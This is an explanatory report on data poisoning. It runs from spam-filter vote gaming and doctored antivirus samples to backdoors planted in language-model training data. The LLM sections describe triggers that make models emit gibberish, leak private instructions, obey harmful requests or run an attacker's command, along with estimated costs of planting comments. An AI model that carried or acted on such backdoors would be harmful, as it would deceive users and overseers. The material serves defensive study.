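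Attackers have also poisoned software packages, the ready-made components that programmers download from public registries. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main registry for JavaScript. It stole programmers' login details and used them to publish infected versions of their packages. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, counted more than 500 compromised packages. A list of trusted publishers would not have stopped the worm, because the infected versions came from the publishers' own accounts. Microsoft (2026) reports that attackers increasingly exploit trusted identities and services.

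Some programmers now wait several days before installing a new package version, so that others have time to find problems. AI developers could likewise delay using newly changed web pages, but this would help only if someone was looking for planted text in the meantime.

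## What happened when attackers poisoned the training data of spam and malware filters?

A filter that keeps up with new spam or malware has to learn partly from what attackers send it. Spammers exploited this at Yahoo and Gmail, and allegedly at Hotmail, by voting that their own spam was legitimate. Someone also planted doctored files among the samples that antivirus companies share. These attacks went on for years, but the filters remained useful. Researchers did more damage in laboratories, but they usually attacked a single filter that lacked a large provider's other defences.

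### The dispute over "Bayesian poisoning"

In the early 2000s spammers often padded their messages with harmless words. People in the industry disagreed about whether this could poison a Bayesian filter, which judges a message by how often its words have appeared in past spam and legitimate mail. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) noted that people's answers tended to match the products they sold. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, said poisoning worked, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said it had little effect. Paul Graham argued that spammers could not know which words were typical of each person's legitimate mail.

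Much of what was called poisoning was really evasion, in which spammers padded messages with harmless words to get them past the filter. Padding poisons a filter only if the filter later trains on the message, for example after the user reports it as spam. The filter then starts to treat the harmless words as signs of spam.

Experiments on evading spam filters gave mixed results. When Graham-Cumming added random words to spam in 2004, only 0.04% of the messages got through. Another team got spam past SpamBayes, a free Bayesian filter, by adding 50 common English words, but critics objected that the test emails lacked most of the header information these filters use. In 2005 Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek found that adding words typical of legitimate mail helped spam get through. Retraining the filter stopped all their attacks, even when the new training mail was poisoned.

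In a 2004 experiment that came closer to real poisoning, researchers at Dalhousie University added common words to the spam used to train and test a filter. In one test, the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67%, so the filter was blocking more legitimate mail.

Graham-Cumming then tried a new attack on a filter that automatically trained on its own verdicts. He sent it spam messages that each contained one made-up word, which diluted the evidence against real spam words. After 341,700 of these messages, the share of real spam that the filter caught fell from 99.8% to just under 97%, and 101 spam messages got through. At the $80 per million that spam services charged a few years later, the attack would have cost about $27, or 27 cents for each message that got through. The spammer would have to repeat it for every user with a personal filter, and the filter's developer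 could defeat it by deleting rare words. Graham-Cumming concluded that Bayesian poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

### How 1% of the training mail disabled a filter

Two years later, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues described a much more effective attack on SpamBayes in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They assumed that the attacker could write the text of an email but not its headers, and that the filter's owner would correctly label every attack email as spam. Each attack email contained tens of thousands of ordinary words. After training on these emails, SpamBayes treated ordinary words as signs of spam and blocked legitimate mail. Users would then have to search their spam folders or turn the filter off, and would see more spam either way.

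Adding 101 attack emails to a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, made the SpamBayes filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attack emails made up 1% of the enlarged set.

The 1% figure understates the attack because the emails were very long. Nelson and colleagues report that 204 of them contained over six times as many words as all the original mail. At that rate, the 101 emails made up about three-quarters of the filter's training text. A limit on message length would probably have stopped this version of the attack. Percentages from different poisoning studies are comparable only if they count the same thing, and studies of language models often count words or tokens instead of messages.

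The same method could block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words that the bid is likely to include. In a test with 20 target emails and a 5,000-message inbox, 300 attack emails changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets, even though the attacker had guessed only 30% of the words in each.

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, which tests each new message before the filter learns from it. The defender trains a small filter on 20 older messages, once with the new message and once without it. Both versions then classify 50 other messages with known labels. The defender repeats this five times with different samples and rejects the new message if it causes too many extra mistakes.

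In a small trial, this defence caught all the dictionary-style attack emails and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack email reduced the test filter's correct verdicts on legitimate mail by an average of at least 6.8, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam. But the defence could not detect the attack on a single future email. It can detect harm only to the kinds of mail it tests, and the 50 known messages did not include that email or anything close to it.

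### Rigged votes at Yahoo, Hotmail and Gmail

Unlike the attackers in that experiment, spammers with accounts at a webmail service could choose labels for their own mail, because users' votes help to train the service's filter. A spammer could send the same message to real users and to accounts they controlled, then use those accounts to vote "not spam". Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, called this vote gaming. It let the spammer's IP addresses send mail for longer before the provider blocked them.

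They studied four months of votes at Yahoo and developed a way to find groups of accounts that voted together. It identified 1.1 million suspicious accounts with a false positive rate of 0.17%. Rao and Reiley report in *The Economics of Spam* that 63% of the "not spam" votes in Yahoo's 2009 data came from users who never voted "spam". This pattern is suspicious because people who bother to vote would normally report some spam too, although a few honest users may vote only to rescue mail that the filter has wrongly blocked.

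Rao and Reiley say that spammers created most of the 1.1 million accounts, while Ramachandran and colleagues describe the accounts as potentially compromised, meaning that spammers may have hijacked them from real users. A provider can make new accounts harder to open, but that doesn't stop spammers from using hijacked accounts, which already have a history of legitimate use.

In June 2010 Microsoft sued several people and companies over a similar scheme at Hotmail. It alleged that they had opened millions of accounts and hired people to mark their spam as legitimate (Scarrow, 2010, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*). According to MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters*, the complaint alleged that the defendants moved up to 200,000 of their own messages a day out of junk folders. An associate then allegedly cited the resulting statistics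 to Microsoft as evidence that people wanted the mail, and Microsoft unblocked it. If the allegations are true, the false votes misled Microsoft's staff as well as its software.

The scheme would have taken a lot of work. Claburn (2010) reports in *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again* that Microsoft also linked the defendants to DeCaptcher, a CAPTCHA-solving service. Solving the CAPTCHAs for a million accounts would have cost between $1,000 and $20,000 at the prices such services charged, and the spammers needed people to do the voting. Terry Zink of Microsoft (2010) thought few spammers would put in the effort. He estimated that a spammer who posed as a trustworthy bulk sender could send a few million messages before Hotmail shut them down.

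Vote gaming continued long after this case. Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, does not say whether any of them got more spam into inboxes. But spammers kept trying, which suggests the attempts either had some success or took very little effort.

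Bursztein recommends three precautions:

- Limit how much of the training data can come from one user or a small group of IP addresses.
- Run each new filter alongside the old one on the same mail, and look for unexpected differences before releasing it.
- Keep a fixed set of attacks and ordinary messages that every new filter must classify correctly.

Gmail also combined several filters with a reputation system, so a spammer who skewed one filter still had to get past the others.

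### An attack that passed the usual tests

Kaspersky's researchers tried poisoning one of their own products. *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, published on the company's research site Securelist, describes a model that holds back suspicious emails until Kaspersky has had time to write new rules. The model examines technical headers and learns from the verdicts of the company's main spam filter rather than from users' votes. The researchers simulated an attacker who sends obvious spam with headers that imitate those of a particular company. The main filter correctly labels these messages as spam, and the model learns to treat the real company's mail as suspicious.

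This attack needed about 5% of the training data. For a model trained on 100 million emails, that would be 5 million messages, and Kaspersky would probably have noticed them. A backdoor needed only 0.1%, or 100,000 messages. Their forged headers also contained the date of the model's release, which caused the model to flag the targeted company's mail on that date. One computer in the Cutwail botnet's fastest operation sent about three times that many messages in a day, although only messages to Kaspersky's customers would count.

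The usual measures of accuracy hardly changed in either case. The target company sent only a small part of all mail, so misclassifying its mail had little effect on the totals. Test data drawn from the same source as poisoned training data can also hide an attack. Here the test data contained the same share of forged messages as the training data, and the poisoned model was scored as correct when it called them spam.

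Kaspersky then compared the spam scores that the old and new models gave legitimate mail, using a statistic that measures the distance between two sets of scores. This detected most of the attacks. It missed a backdoor set to activate on a date one year later, because the model would behave normally until then. Running the new model alongside the old one would miss it for the same reason.

### Misleading the software that writes malware signatures

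In 2006, researchers also began poisoning the training data of malware defences. Polygraph, an experimental system, collected suspicious network traffic and automatically wrote signatures for worms that changed their appearance with each copy. A worm can scramble most of its code but must keep the few bytes that exploit a software fault, so Polygraph looked for byte sequences that every copy shared. *Paragraph*, a paper by Polygraph's designers Newsome, Karp and Song, then showed how a worm could mislead the system.

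In one attack, every copy of the worm carries the same 400 irrelevant features, and Polygraph includes them all in its signature. The worm then drops one feature, so its new copies no longer match. When Polygraph corrects the signature, the worm drops another. In the researchers' simulation of a million vulnerable computers, a worm using this trick infected 330,000 before Polygraph had a correct signature. A worm that changed its appearance but did not use the trick infected 4,990. The simulation assumed that each new signature reached everyone instantly, so a real outbreak could have been worse.

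In a simpler version of the attack, the worm includes each of 400 irrelevant features in a random 99.5% of its copies. After Polygraph has processed 100 copies, about 242 of the features will have appeared in all of them (400 × 0.995¹⁰⁰) and become part of the signature. The next copy has only about a 30% chance of containing all 242 (0.995²⁴²), so the signature misses about 70% of new infections. A rival system called Hamsa missed only 5% under the same conditions, because it stopped adding features once the signature was specific enough to avoid most false alarms.

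All the worm samples in these attacks were correctly labeled, so checking the labels would not have helped. Newsome and colleagues suggested running the vulnerable program and recording which bytes caused the break-in, since the irrelevant ones play no part in it. This method requires more equipment than watching network traffic, but it forces the attacker to change how the worm works.

In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues attacked Polygraph by sending a fake worm along with each real one. Polygraph's designers had reported that it could cope when 80% of its suspicious samples were not worms. Perdisci and colleagues found that 50% could be enough to defeat it if an attacker designed the fakes to resemble the worm in misleading ways. A system's tolerance for accidental errors in its training data is therefore a poor guide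 to how well it will withstand poisoning.

These attacks stayed in the laboratory, partly because systems like Polygraph were not yet widely used, so worm writers had no reason to attack them. Malware detectors that learn from examples later became common products. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2021), Severi and colleagues built backdoors into several such detectors. Their simulated attacker adds an unusual combination of features to harmless files and submits the files to services where antivirus companies collect samples. The detector learns to treat the combination as a sign that a file is harmless, and the attacker then adds it to malware. The attack worked on detectors for Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps. None of the defences the researchers tried stopped it completely.

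### Doctored files among antivirus companies

Antivirus companies share samples and verdicts, often through VirusTotal, a service that scans a submitted file with many antivirus products. A mistake by one company can therefore spread to others.

In 2010, Kaspersky submitted harmless files to VirusTotal and labelled ten of them as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had also labelled them as malicious, according to a Reuters report reprinted by iTnews as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*. Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) about a similar experiment with two slightly altered but harmless files. Seven products flagged them at first, and half of all the products did so a week later, although Dr.Web had never called the files malicious.

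The August 2015 Reuters report contained a much more serious accusation, from two anonymous former Kaspersky employees who said the company had secretly sabotaged rivals for more than ten years. Its engineers had allegedly inserted malicious code into copies of common, legitimate files and submitted them anonymously to VirusTotal, so that rivals' products would learn to detect the altered files and then block the originals as well. Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusation false and said an unknown party had attacked its own products in the same way in 2012. Reuters had no evidence tying Kaspersky to the best-documented incident, so it remains unknown who was responsible.

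That incident took place at Microsoft in March 2013, when customers called to complain that its antivirus program had quarantined a piece of printer software. The company's head of malware research took about six hours to trace the problem to a doctored copy of the same software. Over the next few months, the team found thousands of other harmless files that someone had altered to look malicious. Avast found doctored network drivers, and AVG received waves of doctored files about four times a year for roughly four years.

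Microsoft found the cause of its mistake within a day, but the industry took years to fix the weakness that allowed it. The waves of attacks on AVG ended in early 2013, after it set up special filters and improved its detection. In October 2013, leading antivirus companies met privately in Berlin to discuss the attacks. Security executives told Reuters that by 2015 false positives were much less of a problem, partly because companies had become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict without checking it. AI developers who build on the same public corpora and filters could similarly inherit one another's mistakes.

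### What limited the damage

Large email providers learn from so many people that a spammer needs a lot of accounts to outvote them. Providers can raise that number further by giving less weight to accounts with a suspicious history. Suppose that a spam message goes to 1,000 honest users, 30 of whom report it, and to 200 accounts that the spammer controls (invented figures):

| How the provider counts votes | "Spam" | "Not spam" | Share voting "spam" |
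|---|---|---|---|
| All votes equally | 30 | 200 | 13% |
| Accounts that never report spam count one-twentieth | 30 | 10 | 75% |

The spammer could respond by having the accounts also report other people's spam to look normal. That takes more work and gives the provider accurate votes on those other messages. Hijacked accounts are harder to deal with because they may already have a convincing history.

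Retraining also helped, because new examples can correct what a filter learned from old ones. A spammer has to keep poisoning the filter for the effect to last. But retraining can also add new poisoned examples, so it helps only if the defender collects enough clean ones each time. Providers with millions of active users can usually collect enough. A company that mostly copies its competitors' verdicts may repeat their mistakes when it retrains.

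Visible errors probably helped defenders most, because they provided the evidence needed to correct the attacks' effects. Spammers who rig votes want real people to see their messages, and some of those people will report them. Microsoft learned about the printer software because customers complained.

A more selective attack may produce no complaints. If a poisoned filter blocks a bid from the attacker's competitor, the intended recipient may never know the bid was sent. Similarly, users have nothing to report until a backdoor is triggered. Nearly all the known cases of poisoning outside the laboratory were discovered because they affected many people or left a pattern in a provider's records. A careful attack on a single target could have succeeded without anyone recording it.

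## How much effort does it take to poison a language model's training data?

As few as 250 poisoned documents can make a model do something simple, such as produce gibberish when a prompt contains a chosen phrase. More harmful behaviour has needed far more planted text in experiments, and fine-tuning has sometimes removed most of the effect. Getting text into a training corpus looks cheap enough for one person to try. Researchers have tested all this on models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the effort needed to poison those is unknown.

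### Lapsed domains and well-timed Wikipedia edits

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker's examples were already in the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker could get them there. It starts with datasets that are lists of web addresses, where an attacker can replace pictures by buying the expired domains that hosted them, and calculates what this would cost for ten image datasets.

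An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset for $60 a year. That is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million. The researchers bought six domains from each dataset, returned an error message to every visitor, and recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. The attack made the model misidentify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

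Nobody seems to have used this method in a real attack. Carlini and colleagues searched two of the datasets for domains that had changed both owner and pictures. The only match belonged to a domain reseller that was showing advertisements.

Six of the datasets now come with a hash of each image, which lets users reject any file that has changed. This stops the attack but also discards many harmless files. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Many of the others had probably just been resized or compressed.

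The second method exploited the official copies of Wikipedia, which developers usually use to get its text. Wikipedia produced these copies of the whole encyclopedia twice a month. The software copied articles in a fixed order, so the researchers could predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a particular one. Editors remove most vandalism within minutes, but about 32% of the corrections in the study took more than an hour. A false statement added just before the software reached an article could therefore stay in that copy permanently.

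Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way, and between 0.95% and 25.3% of each edition in another language. They made no edits, and they expected Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its blocking of abusive users to keep a real attacker well below these figures. Wikipedia could also make the attack harder by copying articles in random order, or by waiting a day and applying corrections before releasing the copy.

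Graf and colleagues point out that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in a recent public corpus. Poisoning 6.5% of English Wikipedia would therefore affect a negligible share of the corpus, but more than 400,000 articles. The danger depends on whether a poisoner needs to poison a certain share of the corpus or just a certain number of documents.

### Why 250 documents may be enough

Researchers used to describe the size of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data, which implied that larger models should be harder to poison because they learn from more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), using models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest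 learned from 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of data, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

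The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. An increase of 50 already meant visibly garbled writing, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. In earlier experiments, researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to poison 0.1%, which for this model would be 260 million tokens.

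The number of poisoned examples needed may stay so steady partly because larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the extra clean text. Another reason is probably that the trigger never occurs in the clean text, so adding more clean text doesn't contradict what the model learned about the trigger.

The pattern held in two other tests. Souly and colleagues continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model on data that included poisoned documents, which made it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Phrases that resembled the trigger seldom caused the switch. They then poisoned the fine-tuning of another model so that it would obey harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to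 the attack's success.

These results are less alarming than the number 250 makes them sound. A model easily learns to produce gibberish, which does little harm and is obvious to any user who sees it. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic fine-tuning, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. In the German test, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

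A fixed number of documents is also unlikely to be enough for someone who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained small language models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage followed the poisoned share of the data, *ε*, approximately as

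damage ≈ *C* × *ε*ᵃ

where *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. The researchers proved that in a simple, smooth model of training, *a* would be 2, so a share ten times smaller would do a hundredth of the damage. In their experiments *a* was not a whole number, and it varied with the model's size and the length of training. In either case, the attacker has to plant more text as the corpus grows. Just 0.1% of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens is 15 billion tokens, or about nine million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

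### How many comments would it take?

Posting reader comments is a cheaper way to get text into a corpus than buying domains. Graf and colleagues estimated an inclusion probability of about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents. But only 3.4% of those pages have comments, and software can skip the others with almost no effort, so the number of comments placed is a better measure of effort than the number of pages tried.

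In the simulation, extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of those pages, 28.8% passed the simple rules, 40.4% of these passed the language checks, and 47.1% of what remained passed the quality check, which leaves 5.5%. To get 250 documents into the corpus, an attacker would therefore need

comments placed: 250 / (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300

If every comment required a CAPTCHA, solving them all would have cost between $6 and $126 at the prices solving services charged in 2010.

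The attacker would probably need to post more than 6,300 comments. Only 84,429 of the 372,883 comment pages in a larger sample (23%) let people post without an account. If moderators deleted half of the comments before the crawler arrived (an invented figure), the attacker would need 12,600.

Length may matter more. The planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, or roughly 50 tokens, while the 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Souly and colleagues drew all their documents from the same range of lengths, so their results do not show whether an attack's success depends on the number of documents or the total amount of text. If it depends on the amount of text, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments to survive, which would mean posting around 210,000. That is still modest by the standards of spam, since one hijacked computer could send more emails than that in a day, although posting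 a comment takes more work than sending an email.

The sum also combines results for two kinds of text. Graf and colleagues measured the survival of fluent questions and answers, whereas the 250 documents were partly gibberish. Filters would probably catch gibberish more often, and rewriting by a language model removes it almost entirely.

An attacker might try to improve a comment's odds of survival by testing it against published curation software, as spammers tested their messages against SpamAssassin. Graf and colleagues simulated this with a language model that rewrote each comment over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback. The rewriting did not significantly improve survival, probably because the filters score whole pages and a short comment barely changes a page's score. Of the pages' original comments, 7.2% got through, only slightly above the rate for planted comments.

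### Does the effect survive fine-tuning?

A planted comment matters only if it still affects the model after fine-tuning, because most people use fine-tuned models. Graf and colleagues trained models on comments that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and then fine-tuned them on clean data. They tested whether each model assigned a higher probability to a sentence praising the promoted brand than to the same sentence with the brand names swapped. The table shows how much more often this happened when 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned than when none were.

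| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

All the models picked up the bias about equally in pretraining, but the larger ones lost more of it in fine-tuning. The smallest kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest less than 15%. With a hundredth as much poison, the largest model's preference was 11.2 points higher before fine-tuning and 2.3 points higher after it. The researchers used only 20 test questions for each pair of brands, so differences of two or three points could be mostly noise. When the comments had no labels marking the question and the answer, the largest model showed no bias after fine-tuning.

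An earlier study found more persistent effects. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on sample answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. Three of the four planted behaviours survived:

- producing gibberish after a trigger, in up to 100% of responses
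- repeating private instructions after a trigger
- preferring a chosen product or stating a chosen falsehood, with no trigger needed.

Fine-tuning removed the backdoor that made the model obey harmful requests after a trigger. The backdoor that made it produce gibberish survived, even when only 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens, was poisoned.

Both studies tested a preference for one product over another, and it is not clear why the bias faded less in the 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues. They used different fine-tuning data and wrote their poisoned documents as imitation chats. Graf and colleagues also tried the chat format and still saw the effect fade, so the fine-tuning data may matter more.

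The most worrying result comes from Hu and colleagues, whose backdoor made a model run an attacker's command. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens and put each through three stages of clean fine-tuning. They gave each model 32 attempts at every test request and counted a success if any of them produced the command. When the trigger was ordinary text that could already be on a user's computer, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of requests in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest, which had 4 billion parameters. The largest model's success rate was only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to get into the model's input.

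The effect grew with model size in this experiment but shrank in the one on comments. The results may be compatible. Fine-tuning trains a model to answer ordinary questions, which could overwrite a mild preference between two brands, but the fine-tuning data is unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining rare associations.

The attack took far more than 250 documents. Poisoning 0.1% of the data meant planting about 500,000. With 2,500 documents, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of requests, in a single training run that used the rare trigger. If an attacker could plant documents only by posting comments, then at the survival rates above, planting 2,500 documents would take about 63,000 comments and planting 500,000 would take 12.6 million. A botnet operator might manage the larger number, but millions of similar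 comments would be hard to hide.

No one can say confidently how these results apply to the leading commercial models, which are far larger and learn from trillions of tokens. Many developers also train on specially selected text after pretraining, and Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how well poison survives this stage. Researchers outside the big companies cannot afford to run the experiment at full scale. Zhang and colleagues suggested that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs and measure what remains at the end.

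### Who tries to poison models, and why?

Companies would benefit if chatbots recommended their products, but most marketing aimed at chatbots so far targets the pages they look up while answering, rather than their training data. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a writer who published a fake ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists and found chatbots repeating it within 24 hours. Despite the article's title, 24 hours is too short for the ranking to have reached the chatbots through training. A marketer who poisons training data has to wait months for a new model and may never learn whether the poisoning worked, so it usually makes more sense to target live lookup.

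Governments can be more patient. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a model for European languages, reports that the Pravda network's main aim appears to be to flood language models' training data, which some researchers call "LLM grooming". The network's millions of articles would be more than enough for the attacks described above if they got through curation, but their effect on training is unproven.

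Activists want to damage AI systems in general. Futurism reports that a source told The Register that members of Poison Fountain work for major American AI companies. Insiders might know which kinds of faulty code get past the filters. But general damage depends on the poisoned share of the training data, and the output of such tools makes up a negligible part of FineWeb. The project would have to grow enormously to make a large model measurably worse.

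Some artists want to protect their work from AI companies that use it without permission. Nightshade, a free tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2024, makes small changes to a picture so that an image generator trained on it learns the wrong thing. It has worked in laboratory tests, but there is no public evidence that it has damaged a commercial image generator. Owners of text could have a similar motive. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher might plant a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish when it reads a trigger, then put the trigger on its own pages so that chatbots could not reuse them.

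A more ambitious attacker might try to give an advanced AI system a secret loyalty, so that it later helps them seize power. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, considers this threat. No one is known to have tried this. Such an attacker would probably spend far more than a spammer and would need to succeed only once.

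### What has reached commercial models

Criminals have already profited from a commercial model's output. In November 2024, a ChatGPT user asked for a program to buy cryptocurrency on a trading platform that had no official way for software to connect to it. ChatGPT's code sent the user's digital wallet key to a fraudulent website, and the user lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes of running it. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thieves had spread fake documentation for their site across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other places where programmers look for help.

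To find out how common this was, Chen and colleagues used the text of known scam sites to write ordinary programming requests. They gave these to four commercial models without web search. On average, 4.24% of the programs the models wrote contained a malicious web address. They then collected 1,377 requests that had led all four models to produce such addresses, and tried them on seven models released in 2025. Between 12.9% and 47.3% of the answers were malicious.

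Most programmers face much lower odds, because the first set of requests imitated scam sites and the second included only requests that had already fooled four models. But the models were not searching the web, so they had most likely learned the addresses in training. The scammers may have written their pages mainly to deceive people, and the pages may have ended up in the training data by accident. Either way, the scammers got the benefit of poisoning without having to know anything about AI training.

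State media have had a broader effect. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that commercial models describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably when asked the same questions in Chinese rather than English. That difference alone could reflect what Chinese speakers write generally, but the researchers also found state-coordinated articles in training corpora, and further training on such articles made a model more favourable to the Chinese government. Messing, a co-author, later reported that newer models were better at completing phrases from state media than the models in the original study, though newer models may simply memorise more of everything.

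Most of this is ordinary publishing, and governments controlled their media long before chatbots existed, but it puts a lot of text into training corpora. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) identified 118 million articles from state-owned or state-influenced outlets in the FineWeb corpora. In 2025 these outlets supplied 0.19% of the English pages, and 93% of those pages came from outlets whose content a government controls. That is about 0.18% of all English pages, more than the 0.1% of tokens that researchers poisoned in experiments, although these articles come from many governments and cover many subjects.

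In 2013, government-controlled outlets supplied only 39% of the state media pages. Li and colleagues applied their 2025 classification to every year, but a classification from 2022 shows a similar rise, from 33% to 82%. The sharpest increase began in late 2024, when many independent broadcasters started blocking crawlers and most government-controlled outlets did not. In languages with little text online, state media can be a large part of what a model learns from. State media supplied 7.8% of the pages in Belarusian and 17.8% in Uyghur.

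## How well do filters and other technical defences stop poisoned data?

Technical defences remove most crude poison, such as gibberish, but miss a lot of poison that reads like ordinary writing. A method based on voting gives a mathematical guarantee, but it only covers a small number of poisoned documents and has major drawbacks. Tests of a finished model often miss a backdoor unless the tester uses its trigger. Most published tests of these defences used attacks that weren't designed to evade them, so the defences may do worse in practice.

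### Filters designed for quality

The filters that developers already use rely on bad text looking low in quality. A quality classifier typically learns from pages that resemble Wikipedia or seem educational, and it scores new pages higher the more they look like those. In one of the simulations by Graf and colleagues, a page scored almost 300 times the minimum even though it contained a planted comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia.

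Deduplication can only remove junk that repeats. Graf and colleagues added a step that deletes duplicate documents, but it did not affect whether planted comments survived. The same comment on a thousand different pages produces a thousand different documents. A developer could compare shorter passages instead, but attackers can reword each copy, as the operator of the GR botnet did to get past Google.

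Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction software should separate comments from the main text, so that developers can drop them or filter them more strictly. Developers could also compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. Neither measure would help against pages that attackers publish themselves.

### Searching for unusual text

A defender can also look for text that differs from the rest. The simplest method is to count words. If a strange word appears hundreds of times in a new dataset but almost never in a trusted one, a filter can remove the examples that contain it.

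*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter of this kind on fine-tuning data containing a backdoor triggered by a made-up word. The filter caught every poisoned example and flagged none of the others. But it caught nothing in a poisoned dataset about Israeli dishes, where each example looked innocent on its own, and it wrongly flagged 3.6% of a clean dataset.

A language model can check the examples instead. The one in this study caught all the examples with the made-up word and all those about Israeli dishes, but its instructions described the Israeli dishes attack, which a real defender would seldom know about. It wrongly flagged 7.8% of the clean dataset, about twice as much as the word filter.

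These false positives do less harm than they would in email, because a developer can do without a few percent of its web pages. However, they make each flag very weak evidence of an attack. In a corpus of, say, ten billion documents, a false positive rate of 3.6% would put flags on 360 million harmless documents, compared with perhaps 250 poisoned ones. Nobody could check them all by hand, so the developer would have to delete everything flagged without learning whether anyone had attacked.

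Reading a whole corpus with a language model is expensive but feasible. At an invented price of five cents per million tokens, reading 5.9 trillion tokens, the most used to pretrain any Olmo 3 model, would cost $295,000. That is about a tenth of the cost of training the larger Olmo 3 model.

Other detectors examine how a model represents each example internally. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, spectral signatures. The defender runs every example through a model and records the numbers the model computes along the way. Poisoned examples that share a trigger may share an unusual pattern in these numbers, and the defender removes the examples that show it most strongly. This works only if there are enough poisoned examples to form a visible pattern, and 250 documents among billions would probably be too few.

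Another method removes words strongly associated with one label, such as "spam". According to *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), it works only for classifiers, because the ordinary text used to train language models has no labels.

Draganov and colleagues also produced poisoned fine-tuning data that survived all eleven data-level defences they tried.

### Rewriting the training data

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in clearer prose, which can make them better training data. Rewriting can also destroy poison that depends on exact wording. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in web pages that had passed the quality filters, using at least 257 pages for each kind. A small commercial model then paraphrased every page, one paragraph at a time, in the style of Wikipedia.

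| Planted text | Share that survived | Increase in attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions repeated after a trigger | 1.0% | 100 times |
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% | 83 times |
| Trigger for obeying harmful requests | 6.7% | 15 times |
| Harmful answers that followed that trigger | 70.0% | 1.4 times |
| Claims that one brand or product is better | 65.3% | 1.5 times |

The last column shows how many more attempts an attacker would need to get the same amount of text into the corpus. If planting 250 documents takes about 6,300 comments without rewriting, then with rewriting it would take about 525,000 for gibberish but only about 9,600 for a claim about a brand. The claim survives more often because a good paraphrase preserves a page's meaning, including anything false.

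Without the trigger, the model is unlikely to learn a backdoor from the harmful answers, but it could still become more willing to help with harmful requests. That would at least be easier to notice, because testers would not need to know a trigger.

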